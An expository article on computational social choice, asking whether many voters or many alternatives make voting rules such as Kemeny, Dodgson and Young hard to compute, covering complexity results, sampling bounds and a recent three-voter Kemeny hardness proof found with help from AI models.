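# Does the number of voters or the number of alternatives make social choice intractable?

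## Voters, alternatives and what makes a voting rule intractable

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It is known largely for impossibility theorems, which prove that no voting method has every property one would like. Around 1990, computer scientists pointed out that for some methods, nobody knows how to compute the result in a reasonable time, even when every ballot is known. Computing a rule's outcome from the voters' preferences is called winner determination, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, rank it as the most important computational problem in voting.

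An election can be large because it has many voters or because it has many alternatives. An alternative is anything the group could choose, such as a candidate, a policy, a written statement or a response from an AI model. There is an argument that the number of alternatives, rather than the number of people, is the obstacle to making an AI system reflect the values of a whole population. Describing a few voting rules first makes this argument easier to explain and to question.

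### Three voters and a cycle

In the standard setting, each of n voters ranks all m alternatives without ties, and the list of the n rankings is called the profile. A voting rule assigns an outcome to every profile, usually a winner (or several tied winners) and sometimes a full ranking. There are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, so a voter has six possible ballots with three alternatives and about 3.6 million with ten.

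Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, best first. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although no single voter's ranking does. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and Elkind and colleagues use the same three ballots as their opening example.

The majority margin of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Here it is 2 − 1 = +1. The margins for all pairs make up the pairwise table, with the row alternative measured against the column alternative:

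| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | +1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | – | +1 |
| c | +1 | −1 | – |

An alternative whose row entries are all positive beats every other alternative by majority and is called a Condorcet winner. This table has none, but the four rules that matter most below all still produce a result.

The Borda rule gives an alternative one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it, and adds up the points over the voters. In the example, a earns 2 points from the first voter, none from the second and 1 from the third, for a total of 3. Alternatives b and c also get 3, so all three tie. Unlike the other three rules, the Borda rule can fail to select a Condorcet winner.

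The Kemeny rule chooses a whole ranking, the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. If three voters submit abc, bca and cab, the ranking abc has 4 disagreements, because one voter puts b above a, one puts c above b, and two put c above a. The rankings bca and cab also score 4. The other three rankings are the reverses of these, and a reversed ranking disagrees exactly where the original agreed. Three voters and three pairs give nine comparisons, so each reverse scores 9 − 4 = 5. Three rankings therefore tie for first place, each with a different alternative on top. A fourth voter with the ballot abc would break the tie, because abc would stay at 4 and every other ranking would rise to at least 6.

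Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed his rule in 1876. It chooses the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives in the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. In the example, a loses only to c, and the second voter ranks c directly above a. Swapping them turns bca into bac, and a then beats both b and c two to one. By symmetry, b and c also need one swap each.

The Young rule, from 1977, removes voters rather than changing ballots. An alternative's score is the size of the largest subset of voters in which it beats every other alternative by majority, and the highest score wins. In the example, a beats the others only when the first voter is the only one left, since adding any second voter brings a tie or a defeat. It therefore scores 1, as do the other alternatives. *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, by Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, points out that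 Young's own version accepts ties, and on that version each alternative scores 2. The paper also gives a six-voter election that shows why the search is awkward. An alternative b trails a by four votes to two. Removing one pair of a's supporters brings b level with a but makes b lose to d, because both of those voters preferred b to d, so a different pair has to be removed.

### What "hard to compute" means

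All of this can be done by hand with three alternatives. With twenty, the method used above for Kemeny, which lists every ranking, would have to list about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the input, and whether a better method can avoid that growth.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input. With n voters and m alternatives, adding up Borda points takes about n·m steps. Filling in the pairwise table takes about n·m², because each ballot ranks every pair of alternatives. Doubling the number of voters doubles the number of steps for either task, and doubling the number of alternatives at most quadruples it.

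The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's example, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking 300 given names is quick, but nobody knows a way to find them that is much faster than trying every group of 300. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and no known algorithm for it is polynomial in both n and m. Once the pairwise table is built, scoring every possible ranking from it takes about m!·m² steps.

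Parameterised complexity, unlike that verdict, distinguishes a large number of voters n from a large number of alternatives m. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k, such as the number of alternatives, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial in the input size. The function f may be enormous, but it depends only on k. Lindner and Rothe (2008), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability and Parameterized Complexity, Applied to Problems From Computational Social Choice*, describe an algorithm for Kemeny that takes about 2^m·m²·n steps. It builds the best ranking of each of the 2^m subsets of the alternatives from the best rankings of subsets with one member fewer. Adding ten alternatives multiplies the factor 2^m by 1,024, while the time grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

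A W[1]-hard problem probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm for the chosen parameter, though it may still be solvable in polynomial time for each fixed value of that parameter. Dodgson's rule is an example when the parameter is the number of voters, n. To make an alternative x a Condorcet winner, it is enough to move x upwards, and x can end up in at most m places in each ballot, so one can try all m^n combinations. With 100 alternatives, that is a million cases for three voters and 10²⁰ for ten. An algorithm with running time 2^n·m² would need only about ten million steps for ten voters, but Fellows, Jansen and colleagues (2009) proved in *Determining the Winner of a Dodgson Election is Hard* that the problem is W[1]-hard in n, which is strong evidence that nobody will find an algorithm of that kind.

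A proof that a rule is NP-hard holds unconditionally. Concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm exists requires the assumption that P differs from NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. Reading W[1]-hardness as intractability requires a stronger assumption. Whether P differs from NP remains an open question. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP. This result concerns how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require, and it does not settle the original question.

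Experts disagree about how close the P versus NP question is to being settled. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quote Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, does not expect one in his lifetime. Both think P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do, and a proof of this would only mean that the intractability results for voting no longer rest on an assumption. A proof that P = NP would undermine those results in principle, but Fortnow adds that it might come with an algorithm too slow to use. He also says that even if P ≠ NP, software could cope well with the cases people care about.

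### The 1989 paper

The study of hard voting rules began with *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989), in which Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won under Dodgson's rule. It is also NP-hard to tell whether one candidate does at least as well as another. Lindner and Rothe credit the same paper with the NP-hardness of finding a Kemeny winner. Bartholdi notes on Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* page that a winner's term of office might therefore end before anyone could establish who had won.

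The proof encodes a problem known to be hard as an election. The 1989 version used a problem about covering a set with triples, and Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe later used a close relative of it in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*. In the later version, there are three groups of q items each and a list of permitted triples with one item from each group. The problem is to decide whether some q of these triples contain every item exactly once. The construction turns each item into an alternative and adds a special alternative x. Each triple becomes a voter who ranks its three items directly above x. Further voters are then added so that x falls short of a majority against every item by exactly one ballot.

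To win, x must gain a voter against each of the 3q items, and each swap gains one voter against one item, so x needs at least 3q swaps. Exactly 3q swaps are enough only if q of the voters supply three swaps each and no item is repeated, which means that the puzzle has a solution. Otherwise the score is 3q + 1. A fast way to compute Dodgson scores would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. The election in this construction has 3q + 3 alternatives and nearly two voters for every triple, so both numbers grow with the size of the puzzle.

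Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also found efficient algorithms for a bounded number of alternatives and for a bounded number of voters, according to Lindner and Rothe. For few alternatives, they wrote Dodgson's rule as an integer program, a system of linear conditions on whole-number unknowns. Voters with identical ballots are interchangeable, so the program needs only to count, for each ranking, how many voters move the alternative up by each possible number of places. That makes at most m!·m unknowns, by the count in McCabe-Dansted's *Approximability and Computational Feasibility of Dodgson's Rule*, or 18 for three alternatives, 600 for five and 36 million for ten. This bound does not depend on the number of voters, so a general theorem on integer programs with few unknowns makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in m, though Caragiannis and colleagues concede that the function of m in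 the running time is very large.

The m^n search described earlier runs in polynomial time for each fixed number of voters n, but the exponent grows with n. Dodgson's rule is therefore manageable when there are few voters or few candidates, and hard only when there are many of both. Kemeny's rule stays NP-hard even with a small constant number of voters, so which number makes the problem hard depends on the voting rule.

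### The argument

The argument that the alternatives are the obstacle goes like this:

1. More voters add only counting work.
2. Hard rules become hard as the alternatives multiply.
3. The possible behaviours of an AI system are too many to list.
4. So, in aggregating many people's values to guide such a system, the alternatives and not the population are the bottleneck.

The pairwise table supports the claim about counting. For a fixed set of alternatives, a million more ballots change the numbers in the table's cells but add no cells. The claim is less obviously true of the Young rule, where the direct method goes through 2^n subsets of the voters. The claim about hard rules fits the 2^m in the Kemeny algorithm well but fits Dodgson's rule only in part. For AI behaviour, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is too many for any voter to rank.

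"Bottleneck" could refer to the time needed to compute an outcome, the number of people who must be consulted, or the difficulty of finding good alternatives to put to them. NP-hardness concerns only computing time. Even when votes can be counted quickly, consulting the population may be difficult, and the outcome will be poor if every option on the ballot is poor.

Even if each premise is true, the conclusion does not follow without two further steps. One is that the aggregation needs a hard rule. Borda winners can be computed quickly, and so can winners under the Copeland rule, which scores alternatives by their head-to-head wins and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. A rule can therefore respect majorities without being hard to compute, though stronger requirements may make hardness unavoidable. Bartholdi and colleagues proposed a class of "impracticality theorems", under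 which any fair voting scheme requires excessive computation in the worst case. How much such theorems prove depends on what "fair" includes. Lindner and Rothe report that Kemeny's is the only rule that treats all alternatives alike, elects Condorcet winners and is consistent, meaning roughly that when two groups of voters separately reach the same result, the combined group reaches it too. Anyone who requires all three properties must therefore use an NP-hard rule, but this is no longer necessary if consistency is dropped.

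The other step treats having too many alternatives to list as the same difficulty as NP-hardness, though the two seem different. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, which in the standard setting already contains every voter's ranking of every alternative. By that measure Borda is easy for any m, even m = 10⁴⁰⁰, where a single ballot would be too long to write down. Kemeny is NP-hard, and can be hard to compute even when each ballot would fit on a sheet of paper. A proof that computing a Kemeny ranking is hard for long lists therefore doesn't directly apply when there is no list, and a remedy for one problem, such as a rule that is easier to compute, may not help with the other.

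## Why a large electorate is cheap to count and to sample

The claim that more voters add only counting work is easiest to check for the Kemeny rule. A ranking's Kemeny score is its total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters, so anyone who knows how many voters prefer each alternative to each other one can score any ranking without going back to the ballots. These counts can be calculated from the pairwise table of majority margins and the number of voters. If n people vote and a's majority margin over b is g, then (n − g)/2 of them prefer b.

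### Kemeny rankings from the pairwise table

One pass over the ballots fills in the table in about n·m² steps. Different regions can count separately and then add their tables together.

The remaining task is to find the ranking with the lowest score. The algorithm that works through subsets of the alternatives does this without trying all m! rankings. Bredereck (2010), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, describes it as follows. Take a subset S of the alternatives and put one member, c, first. This costs one disagreement each time a voter prefers another member of S to c. The cost is the same however the other members are arranged below c, so they can go in whatever order is best among themselves. If K(S) is the lowest possible score on S, and N(d, c) is the number of voters who prefer d to c, then

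K(S) = the smallest value, over all c in S, of K(S without c) + the sum of N(d, c) over the other members d of S.

A single alternative has K = 0, and the algorithm works upwards from there to larger subsets. Suppose four voters cast the ballots abc, abc, bca and cab. The best orders for the pairs a, b and b, c are ab and bc, with one disagreement each. The voters split evenly on a and c, so either order has two disagreements. For all three alternatives, putting a first creates 3 disagreements, and the best order of b and c adds 1, for a total of 4. Putting b first gives 4 + 2 = 6, and putting c first gives 5 + 1 = 6, so the winning ranking is abc. With three alternatives this saves little work, but with twenty the algorithm considers about a million subsets instead of quintillions of rankings.

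There are 2^m subsets, and each takes at most about m² steps, because there are up to m choices for c and up to m counts to add for each choice. The usual published bound, 2^m·m²·n, has an extra factor of n. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) derives this bound for a generalised Kemeny rule that looks at larger sets of alternatives as well as pairs. The factor of n arises there because the algorithm goes back to every ballot for every subset. For the ordinary rule, the algorithm can go through the ballots once to build the pairwise table and then read the counts from it, so the total is about n·m² + 2^m·m² steps.

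The table below applies this formula to everyone on earth voting on a short list of alternatives, and to three people voting on a long list.

| | 8 billion voters, 10 alternatives | 3 voters, 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the pairwise table | 8 × 10¹¹ steps | 30,000 steps |
| Finding the best ranking | about 100,000 steps | about 10³⁴ steps |

At a billion steps a second, one processor would finish the global count in about 13 minutes and then find the ranking in a fraction of a millisecond. The three-person election would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ years, roughly 30 million times the age of the universe. That figure is for this particular algorithm, and a better one might be faster on many elections, but Kemeny's rule is already NP-hard with four voters.

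Bredereck implemented the algorithm and found it practical for up to about 30 candidates; the number of votes made no noticeable difference. One test used the Formula One seasons from 1961 to 2008, with each race as a voter and each driver as an alternative. An extra race would therefore add only one ballot to the count, while an extra driver would roughly double the search. The program solved almost every season within a few hours. For 2006, the Kemeny ranking of 18 drivers had the same top three as the official one but put Kimi Räikkönen ahead of Giancarlo Fisichella.

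### Dodgson and Young elections as counts of ballots

The pairwise table is not enough to compute Dodgson's rule. Suppose three voters submit cbad, cdab and acbd, and in a second election three voters submit cabd, cdba and acbd. Both elections have the same pairwise table, in which a beats b and d but loses to c, each by two votes to one. So a needs one more voter to rank it above c. In the second election, swapping c and a in the first ballot is enough. In the first election, a needs two swaps, because another alternative stands between c and a in both ballots that rank c higher.

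However, we only need to know how many voters submitted each ranking. The integer program by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick uses only these counts, and Bredereck, Chen and colleagues write it out in full in *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014). To find the Dodgson score of an alternative c, let x(i, j) be the number of voters with ranking i for whom c moves up j places. The program minimises the total number of swaps, the sum of j·x(i, j), under two kinds of constraint. For each ranking i, the values x(i, j) must add up to the number of voters who submitted it. For each rival, the moves must put c above that rival for enough voters that c wins their pairwise contest.

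Suppose three voters submit abc, three submit bca and two submit cab. Alternative a beats b by five to three but loses to c by three to five, so a needs two more voters against c. All five ballots that rank c above a have the two adjacent, so the Dodgson score of a is 2. With a billion identical voters in place of each one, a has 3 billion supporters against c and needs 4,000,000,001, so the score rises to 1,000,000,001. The program now has larger constants, but leaving out impossible moves, it still has six unknowns: one for the abc voters, who already have a on top, three for the bca voters and two for the cab voters.

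Solving integer programs is NP-hard in general, but Hendrik Lenstra published a proof in 1983 that for any fixed number of unknowns it takes only time polynomial in the length of the input. That length includes the number of digits in the constants, and going from 8 voters to 8 billion adds nine digits to the size of the electorate. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008), which uses the same method for related problems, notes that the constants can grow without limit while the number of unknowns stays the same.

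Lenstra's theorem also improves on an earlier result about Dodgson's rule. Hemaspaandra and colleagues asked whether the rule's hardness comes from the number of candidates, and found a polynomial-time algorithm for at most k candidates, but the degree of the polynomial is exponential in k. Such a running time would be impractical for a large electorate, since 8 billion to the tenth power is about 10⁹⁹. Lenstra's theorem makes the rule fixed-parameter tractable in m, so the exponent on the size of the electorate stays the same however many alternatives there are.

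The claim about counting also holds for the Young rule, even though the direct method searches through 2^n subsets of the voters, because voters with identical ballots are again interchangeable. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2019) gives an integer program whose unknowns are the numbers of voters to keep for each distinct ballot. For every rival, at least as many kept voters must prefer candidate c as prefer the rival. The program tests whether c can reach a given total of kept voters, and binary search finds the largest such total. In the election with 8 billion voters, the program has three unknowns. The best subset for candidate a contains all 3 billion abc voters and 2,999,999,999 of the others, so the Young score of a is 5,999,999,999, or 6 billion in the version that accepts ties.

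The running time that Lenstra's theorem guarantees for these programs contains what Bredereck and colleagues call a huge exponential function of the number of unknowns. The Dodgson program can have up to 600 unknowns with only five alternatives, and even a function as mild as 2^p is about 10¹⁸⁰ for p = 600. Bredereck and colleagues therefore regard the result as a way of classifying the problem rather than a practical method, and they list finding more direct algorithms as a research challenge. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) makes the program smaller by ignoring the order of the candidates below the one being scored, which never affects the answer. This reduces the limit to about 2.7 × m! unknowns for m alternatives, which is 326 for five and just under 10 million for ten. These numbers are still far too large for the theorem to guarantee a usable running time.

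Grouping identical ballots also may not save space, even with fairly few alternatives. Thirteen alternatives have 6.2 billion possible rankings, fewer than the number of people alive, but 14 have 87 billion, so everyone on earth could submit a different ballot and the list of distinct ballots could be as long as the list of voters. The actual list would probably be much shorter because opinions cluster, but this isn't guaranteed. The pairwise table for 14 alternatives always has only 91 pairs. The claim that voters add only counting work is therefore much more useful in practice for Kemeny than for Dodgson or Young, whose searches may be impractical even with few alternatives.

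### When the input is a list of counts

A list of 8 billion ballots is at least 8 billion entries long, so an algorithm that visits the voters one at a time still counts as efficient. If the input instead lists each distinct ballot once, with the number of voters who cast it, 8 billion identical ballots take up one line. Visiting every voter then takes exponentially many steps relative to the length of the input. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra studied election problems under this second format, which is a stricter test of whether a large electorate adds difficulty. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, uses this format for elections.

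They studied computing winners and several forms of interference, such as deciding whether an organiser can make a favourite win by adding at most k voters from a pool. They found no natural problem that could be solved in polynomial time with listed ballots but not with counts. Often the old algorithm needed only a small change. Where it added voters one by one until a rival's score reached a limit, the new one uses division to calculate how many to add at once. Methods that route votes through a network of limited capacities work unchanged, because the counts become capacities. Algorithms that step through every possible score do not carry over, and some of those problems needed a new approach.

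Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's finding covers only the problems they examined, and they built an artificial exception themselves. It uses a rule under which a candidate wins with exactly half of all approvals, and the organiser wants to make candidate p win by adding other candidates to the ballot. If K voters approve only p, and each other candidate has a separate group of supporters, then p wins exactly when the added candidates' groups sum to K. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a target is easy when the numbers are small and NP-hard when they can be exponentially large. They also contrast counts with weighted votes, which cannot be split and often do make problems harder.

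Kemeny winner determination is the one natural problem in their study that gets harder. With listed ballots it is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ (Theta-2-p), meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. With counts it is complete for Δ₂ᵖ (Delta-2-p), which contains Θ₂ᵖ. Both classes consist of problems a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step. In Δ₂ᵖ, the algorithm can make a polynomial number of queries to the oracle, each of which can depend on earlier answers. In Θ₂ᵖ, the number of queries can grow only logarithmically with the input length.

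The link with elections is the search for the lowest Kemeny score. One can ask the oracle whether any ranking scores at most k, and each answer halves the range of possible scores. With 8 voters and 10 alternatives, the score lies between 0 and 360, so nine questions are enough. With 8 billion voters, the upper limit is 360 billion, and 39 questions are enough. One more question determines whether a ranking with a particular alternative on top has the lowest score. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the input length if the input lists every ballot, but in proportion to the length of the counts if the input consists of counts, because each additional digit adds three or four questions.

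Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's hardness proof suggests that a better search would not eliminate these extra questions. They build elections with exponentially large counts, whose binary digits encode the smallest solution to a logical formula. The sizes of the voter groups therefore carry information that a small electorate could not, so for Kemeny it is not strictly true that voters add only counting work.

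This exception barely weakens the broader argument. Kemeny was already NP-hard before the change of format, and if P equalled NP, both classes would collapse to P. The construction also requires the number of alternatives to grow. With ten alternatives, the search through subsets takes about 100,000 steps for any electorate, though the arithmetic takes slightly longer for a larger one. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that with only four distinct ballots, the problem stays at the lower level, Θ₂ᵖ, however many voters submit each one. They left open which class describes the Dodgson and Young problems when the input consists of counts.

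### How many voters to ask

Collecting 8 billion ballots is slow, even if counting them is quick. Random sampling can greatly reduce the number of people who must be consulted. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2018) analyses the obvious method of holding the election among a random sample of voters and announcing the sample's winner.

They define the margin of victory as the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner, and they assume it is at least ε·n. The method must name the correct winner with probability at least 1 − δ. Each sampled voter reveals a full ranking, and they assume nothing else about how opinions are distributed. For Borda, they prove that about log(m/δ)/ε² voters are enough and that, for a fixed δ, every method needs at least a constant multiple of log(m)/ε².

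In *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2016), Dey gives versions of these bounds with explicit constants. The last column of the table below gives their values for ten alternatives, a margin of at least 5 percent of the voters and a 1 percent chance of error. Plurality elects the alternative with the most first-place votes. Single transferable vote repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and passes each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot.

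| Rule | Number of voters that is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (9/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) | 9,500 |
| Borda | (9/(2ε²))·ln(2m/δ) | 13,700 |
| Single transferable vote | (3m²/ε²)·(m·ln 2 + ln(2m/δ)) | 1.74 million |
| Copeland | (25/(2ε²))·(ln(2m/δ))³ | 2.2 million |
| Any rule that depends only on each ranking's share of the vote | (9·(m!)²/(2ε²))·ln(2·m!/δ) | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

None of the formulas contains n, so a sample of 13,700 voters is enough for Borda in a city of a million people or in a world of 8 billion.

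The proof for Borda shows why. Suppose w wins, and consider a ballot that ranks w above some rival x. Moving x to the top and w to the bottom reduces w's lead over x by at least m − 1 points. If the margin of victory is ε·n, making this change in ε·n/2 ballots can't change the winner, so w's lead must be at least (m − 1)·ε·n/2. We therefore only have to estimate each alternative's average score from the sample to within a fixed fraction of the Borda scale. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the sample size, not the population size. The log m appears because all m estimates have to be accurate at the same time.

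Extra alternatives therefore add few voters to a Borda sample. With a million alternatives instead of ten, the bound rises only from 13,700 to about 34,400, although each sampled voter would have to rank all million alternatives. For plurality, the sample size doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, because the first-place shares add up to one, so only a few alternatives can have large shares.

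The bound for single transferable vote is much larger because an error in any round can change which alternative drops out. The proof requires accurate first-place counts for every possible set of remaining alternatives, of which there are about 2^m. It also divides the permitted error by m, because small changes can accumulate over the rounds. Together these steps make the bound grow roughly as m³. But the best lower bound in Bhattacharyya and Dey is only about log(1/δ)/ε², so the m³ growth may come more from the method of proof than from the rule.

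The table has no row for Kemeny. Only the general bound covers it, and for ten alternatives that bound is 60 million times the world's population, too large to be useful even though it is independent of n. Sampling gives a more useful guarantee if a nearly optimal ranking is acceptable. By a standard inequality, a random sample of about 45,500 voters is enough to estimate all 45 pairwise shares to within one percentage point, with 99 percent probability. The Kemeny ranking of the sample then has at most 0.9 more disagreements per voter, out of 45 pairs, than the best ranking for the whole population. The sample may still give the wrong winner when two alternatives are very close, but the loss from choosing the wrong ranking is small.

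### What sampling cannot fix

Sampling helps much less when an election is close. If a single ballot could change the winner, a sample that omits that ballot may give the wrong answer, so everyone has to be asked. The required sample grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin quadruples it. For Borda with ten alternatives, a margin of 0.1 percent requires about 34 million voters, and a margin of 0.01 percent requires 3.4 billion. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a result by Lirong Xia that if voters choose their ballots independently from the same distribution, the margin of victory is very likely to be of the order of either n or √n votes. If it is of the order of √n, then 1/ε² is of the order of n, and sampling has no advantage over counting every ballot.

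The organisers also have to know a lower limit for the margin before they choose the sample size. Dey shows that they can estimate the margin from a sample too. For scoring rules such as Borda, (12/ε²)·ln(2m/δ) voters are enough to estimate it to within a third of its true value plus ε·n. In the example above, that is about 36,500 voters, and again the number does not depend on the size of the electorate.

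A biased sample is a more serious problem, because making it larger may not help. Suppose 52 percent of people prefer a to b, but the sampling method under-represents a's supporters by three percentage points. The sample will tend to show b ahead by 51 to 49, and a larger one will only make the wrong result look more certain. Dey, Kar and Sanyal (2022), in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections*, measure such bias by γ, the largest error in the probability of reaching any group of voters. They assume that γ is much smaller than the margin ε, and show that a plurality sample then has to grow in proportion to 1/(ε − γ)². With a margin of 5 percent and a bias of 1 percent, this factor is 625 instead of 400, so the sample has to be about 56 percent larger. A population of 8 billion does not require a larger sample, but it may be much harder to reach everyone in it with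 equal probability.

The required sample size also depends on how an election combines votes. Dey and colleagues consider elections in which each district chooses a winner by plurality and the candidate who wins the most districts wins overall. A sampler must choose enough districts and enough voters within each, and both numbers grow with 1/ε². Dey and colleagues prove that any such two-stage method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ voters. With a 5 percent margin and a 1 percent chance of error, the constants in their algorithm lead to about 450 billion draws, against about 6,400 under their bound for plurality without districts. The larger number does not depend on n, but it exceeds any realistic electorate, so the guarantee is of no practical use at that margin.

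Sampling reduces the number of ballots but not the number of alternatives, and the result still has to be computed from the sample. With 100 alternatives, replacing 8 billion voters with a few thousand makes the pairwise table quicker to fill in, but the Kemeny search still takes about 10³⁴ steps. Dodgson's rule is easy to compute when there are very few voters, but a sample of thousands is much too large for the method that tries m^n combinations of moves.

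## Ranking rules that are hard with three voters

Kemeny rankings are easy to compute with two voters but hard with three or more. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved in July 2026 that the rule is NP-hard with exactly three voters. These proofs are the strongest evidence that hard rules become hard as the number of alternatives grows, because an election with three voters can grow only by adding alternatives.

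Hardness for a constant number of voters is also a stronger result than W[1]-hardness in the number of voters, n. Dodgson's rule is W[1]-hard in n, but it can be computed by searching through m^n combinations of moves, where m is the number of alternatives. With three voters, that is only m³ combinations. Kemeny's rule has no algorithm with a running time like m^n unless P equals NP, because such an algorithm would solve the NP-hard three-voter case in polynomial time.

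### Kemeny rankings and majority cycles

The pairwise table can be drawn as a graph in which each alternative is a point and an arc runs from a to b if a majority prefers a to b. The weight of the arc is the majority margin, and a tied pair has no arc. A ranking reverses the arc from a to b if it places b above a.

Any ranking disagrees with some voters on every pair that divides them. If it follows the majority, it disagrees only with the minority. If it follows the minority, it disagrees with the majority instead, and the difference is the margin. So

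Kemeny score = the sizes of the minorities, added over all pairs + the weights of the reversed arcs.

Rankings differ in score only by the arcs they reverse, because the minorities add the same amount to every score. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so computing a Kemeny ranking means finding the lightest set of arcs whose reversal removes all cycles from the graph. This is the feedback arc set problem. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, the three minorities add up to 3, and the arcs from a to b, b to c and c to a form a cycle. Reversing any one of them adds 1, which gives the lowest score of 4.

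A single voter's ballot is its own Kemeny ranking. Two voters are also easy, because either ballot is a Kemeny ranking. A pair they rank differently is tied and has no arc, so every arc agrees with both ballots, and the arcs can form a cycle only when there are at least three voters.

A hardness proof starts from a difficult graph and has to construct voters whose majorities produce it. McGarvey showed in 1953 that such voters always exist, using two voters for each arc. Later constructions need only on the order of m/log m voters for m alternatives. But Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) point out in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* that no constant number of voters can produce every graph. A proof that relies on arbitrary graphs therefore lets the number of voters grow with the number of alternatives, so it cannot show which of the two causes the difficulty.

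### From four voters to three

Some elections have few voters and many alternatives. Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar wanted to merge the results of several search engines, where each engine is a voter and each web page is an alternative. In 2001 they proved that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard with four voters. Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng corrected a minor error in the proof in 2009.

Bachmeier and colleagues found a short way to explain the four-voter result. Take any directed graph and put a new alternative x in the middle of each arc, so that an arc from a to b becomes one from a to x and one from x to b. Reversing either half breaks the same cycles as reversing the original arc, so the smallest number of reversals stays the same. Two voters can produce all the first halves. One lists each original alternative followed immediately by the midpoints of its outgoing arcs. The other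 reverses the order of these groups and the order of the midpoints within each group, but keeps the original alternative first. The two voters then agree only that each original alternative ranks above its own outgoing midpoints. Another two voters produce the second halves in the same way, so four voters are enough.

This construction needs ties, since most pairs in the new graph have no arc. When an odd number of voters each rank every alternative, no pair can tie, so every pair has an arc and the graph is a tournament. A proof for an odd number of voters therefore has to specify all the extra arcs and still encode the original problem. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the feedback arc set problem is still NP-hard on tournaments, and Alon proved in 2006 that it is. Conitzer soon found a more explicit proof.

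Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven voters can produce a slightly modified version of Conitzer's tournaments. One voter's complete ranking matches many of the arcs. Three pairs of voters reverse the others, because two voters who agree on a pair of alternatives outweigh the single voter. Hardness for seven voters extends to every larger odd number, since adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin. The same argument extends the result for four voters to every larger even number, so only three and five remained open.

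According to Bachmeier and colleagues, some tournaments with only eight alternatives cannot arise from three voters, and Peters notes that some of Conitzer's tournaments cannot either. Reducing the number of voters in the proof from seven to three therefore required a new family of tournaments.

AI models found that family. Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. In July 2026 Peters gave the problem to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model in a mode that makes heavy use of subagents. Peters included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues in the prompt, and warned the model against trying to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, the approach that had failed in earlier attempts. After working autonomously for about 6 hours and 45 minutes, the model returned a correct proof for five voters. The proof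 was complicated, and one component had 26 candidates, compared with six in the current version.

Peters next asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to work on the three-voter case. It made little progress but left notes and scripts. Given these and the five-voter proof, GPT 5.6 produced a proof for three voters in roughly four hours. Peters then worked with the models to simplify the argument, contributed some of the simplifications, and wrote the paper, finding current models "really very bad at explaining their thinking to humans". With help from Claude models, Peters also formalised the correctness of the reduction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Madarasi's paper, which was essentially complete when Peters's appeared, gives a second, independent proof of the result.

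### A three-voter election that solves maximum cut

The maximum cut problem is to divide a graph's vertices into a left and a right side so that as many edges as possible are cut, meaning that they run between the sides. The problem is NP-hard, and Peters shows how to turn any graph into a three-voter election whose Kemeny ranking gives the best division.

Each vertex becomes a group of six blocks, A to F, and each block contains W = 1000(v + 1)⁴ alternatives, where v is the number of vertices in the graph. All members of a block have the same results against any alternative outside it, and they can be kept together without making the ranking worse. A block therefore acts like a single heavily weighted alternative. Within a group, each block beats the blocks with later letters, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C.

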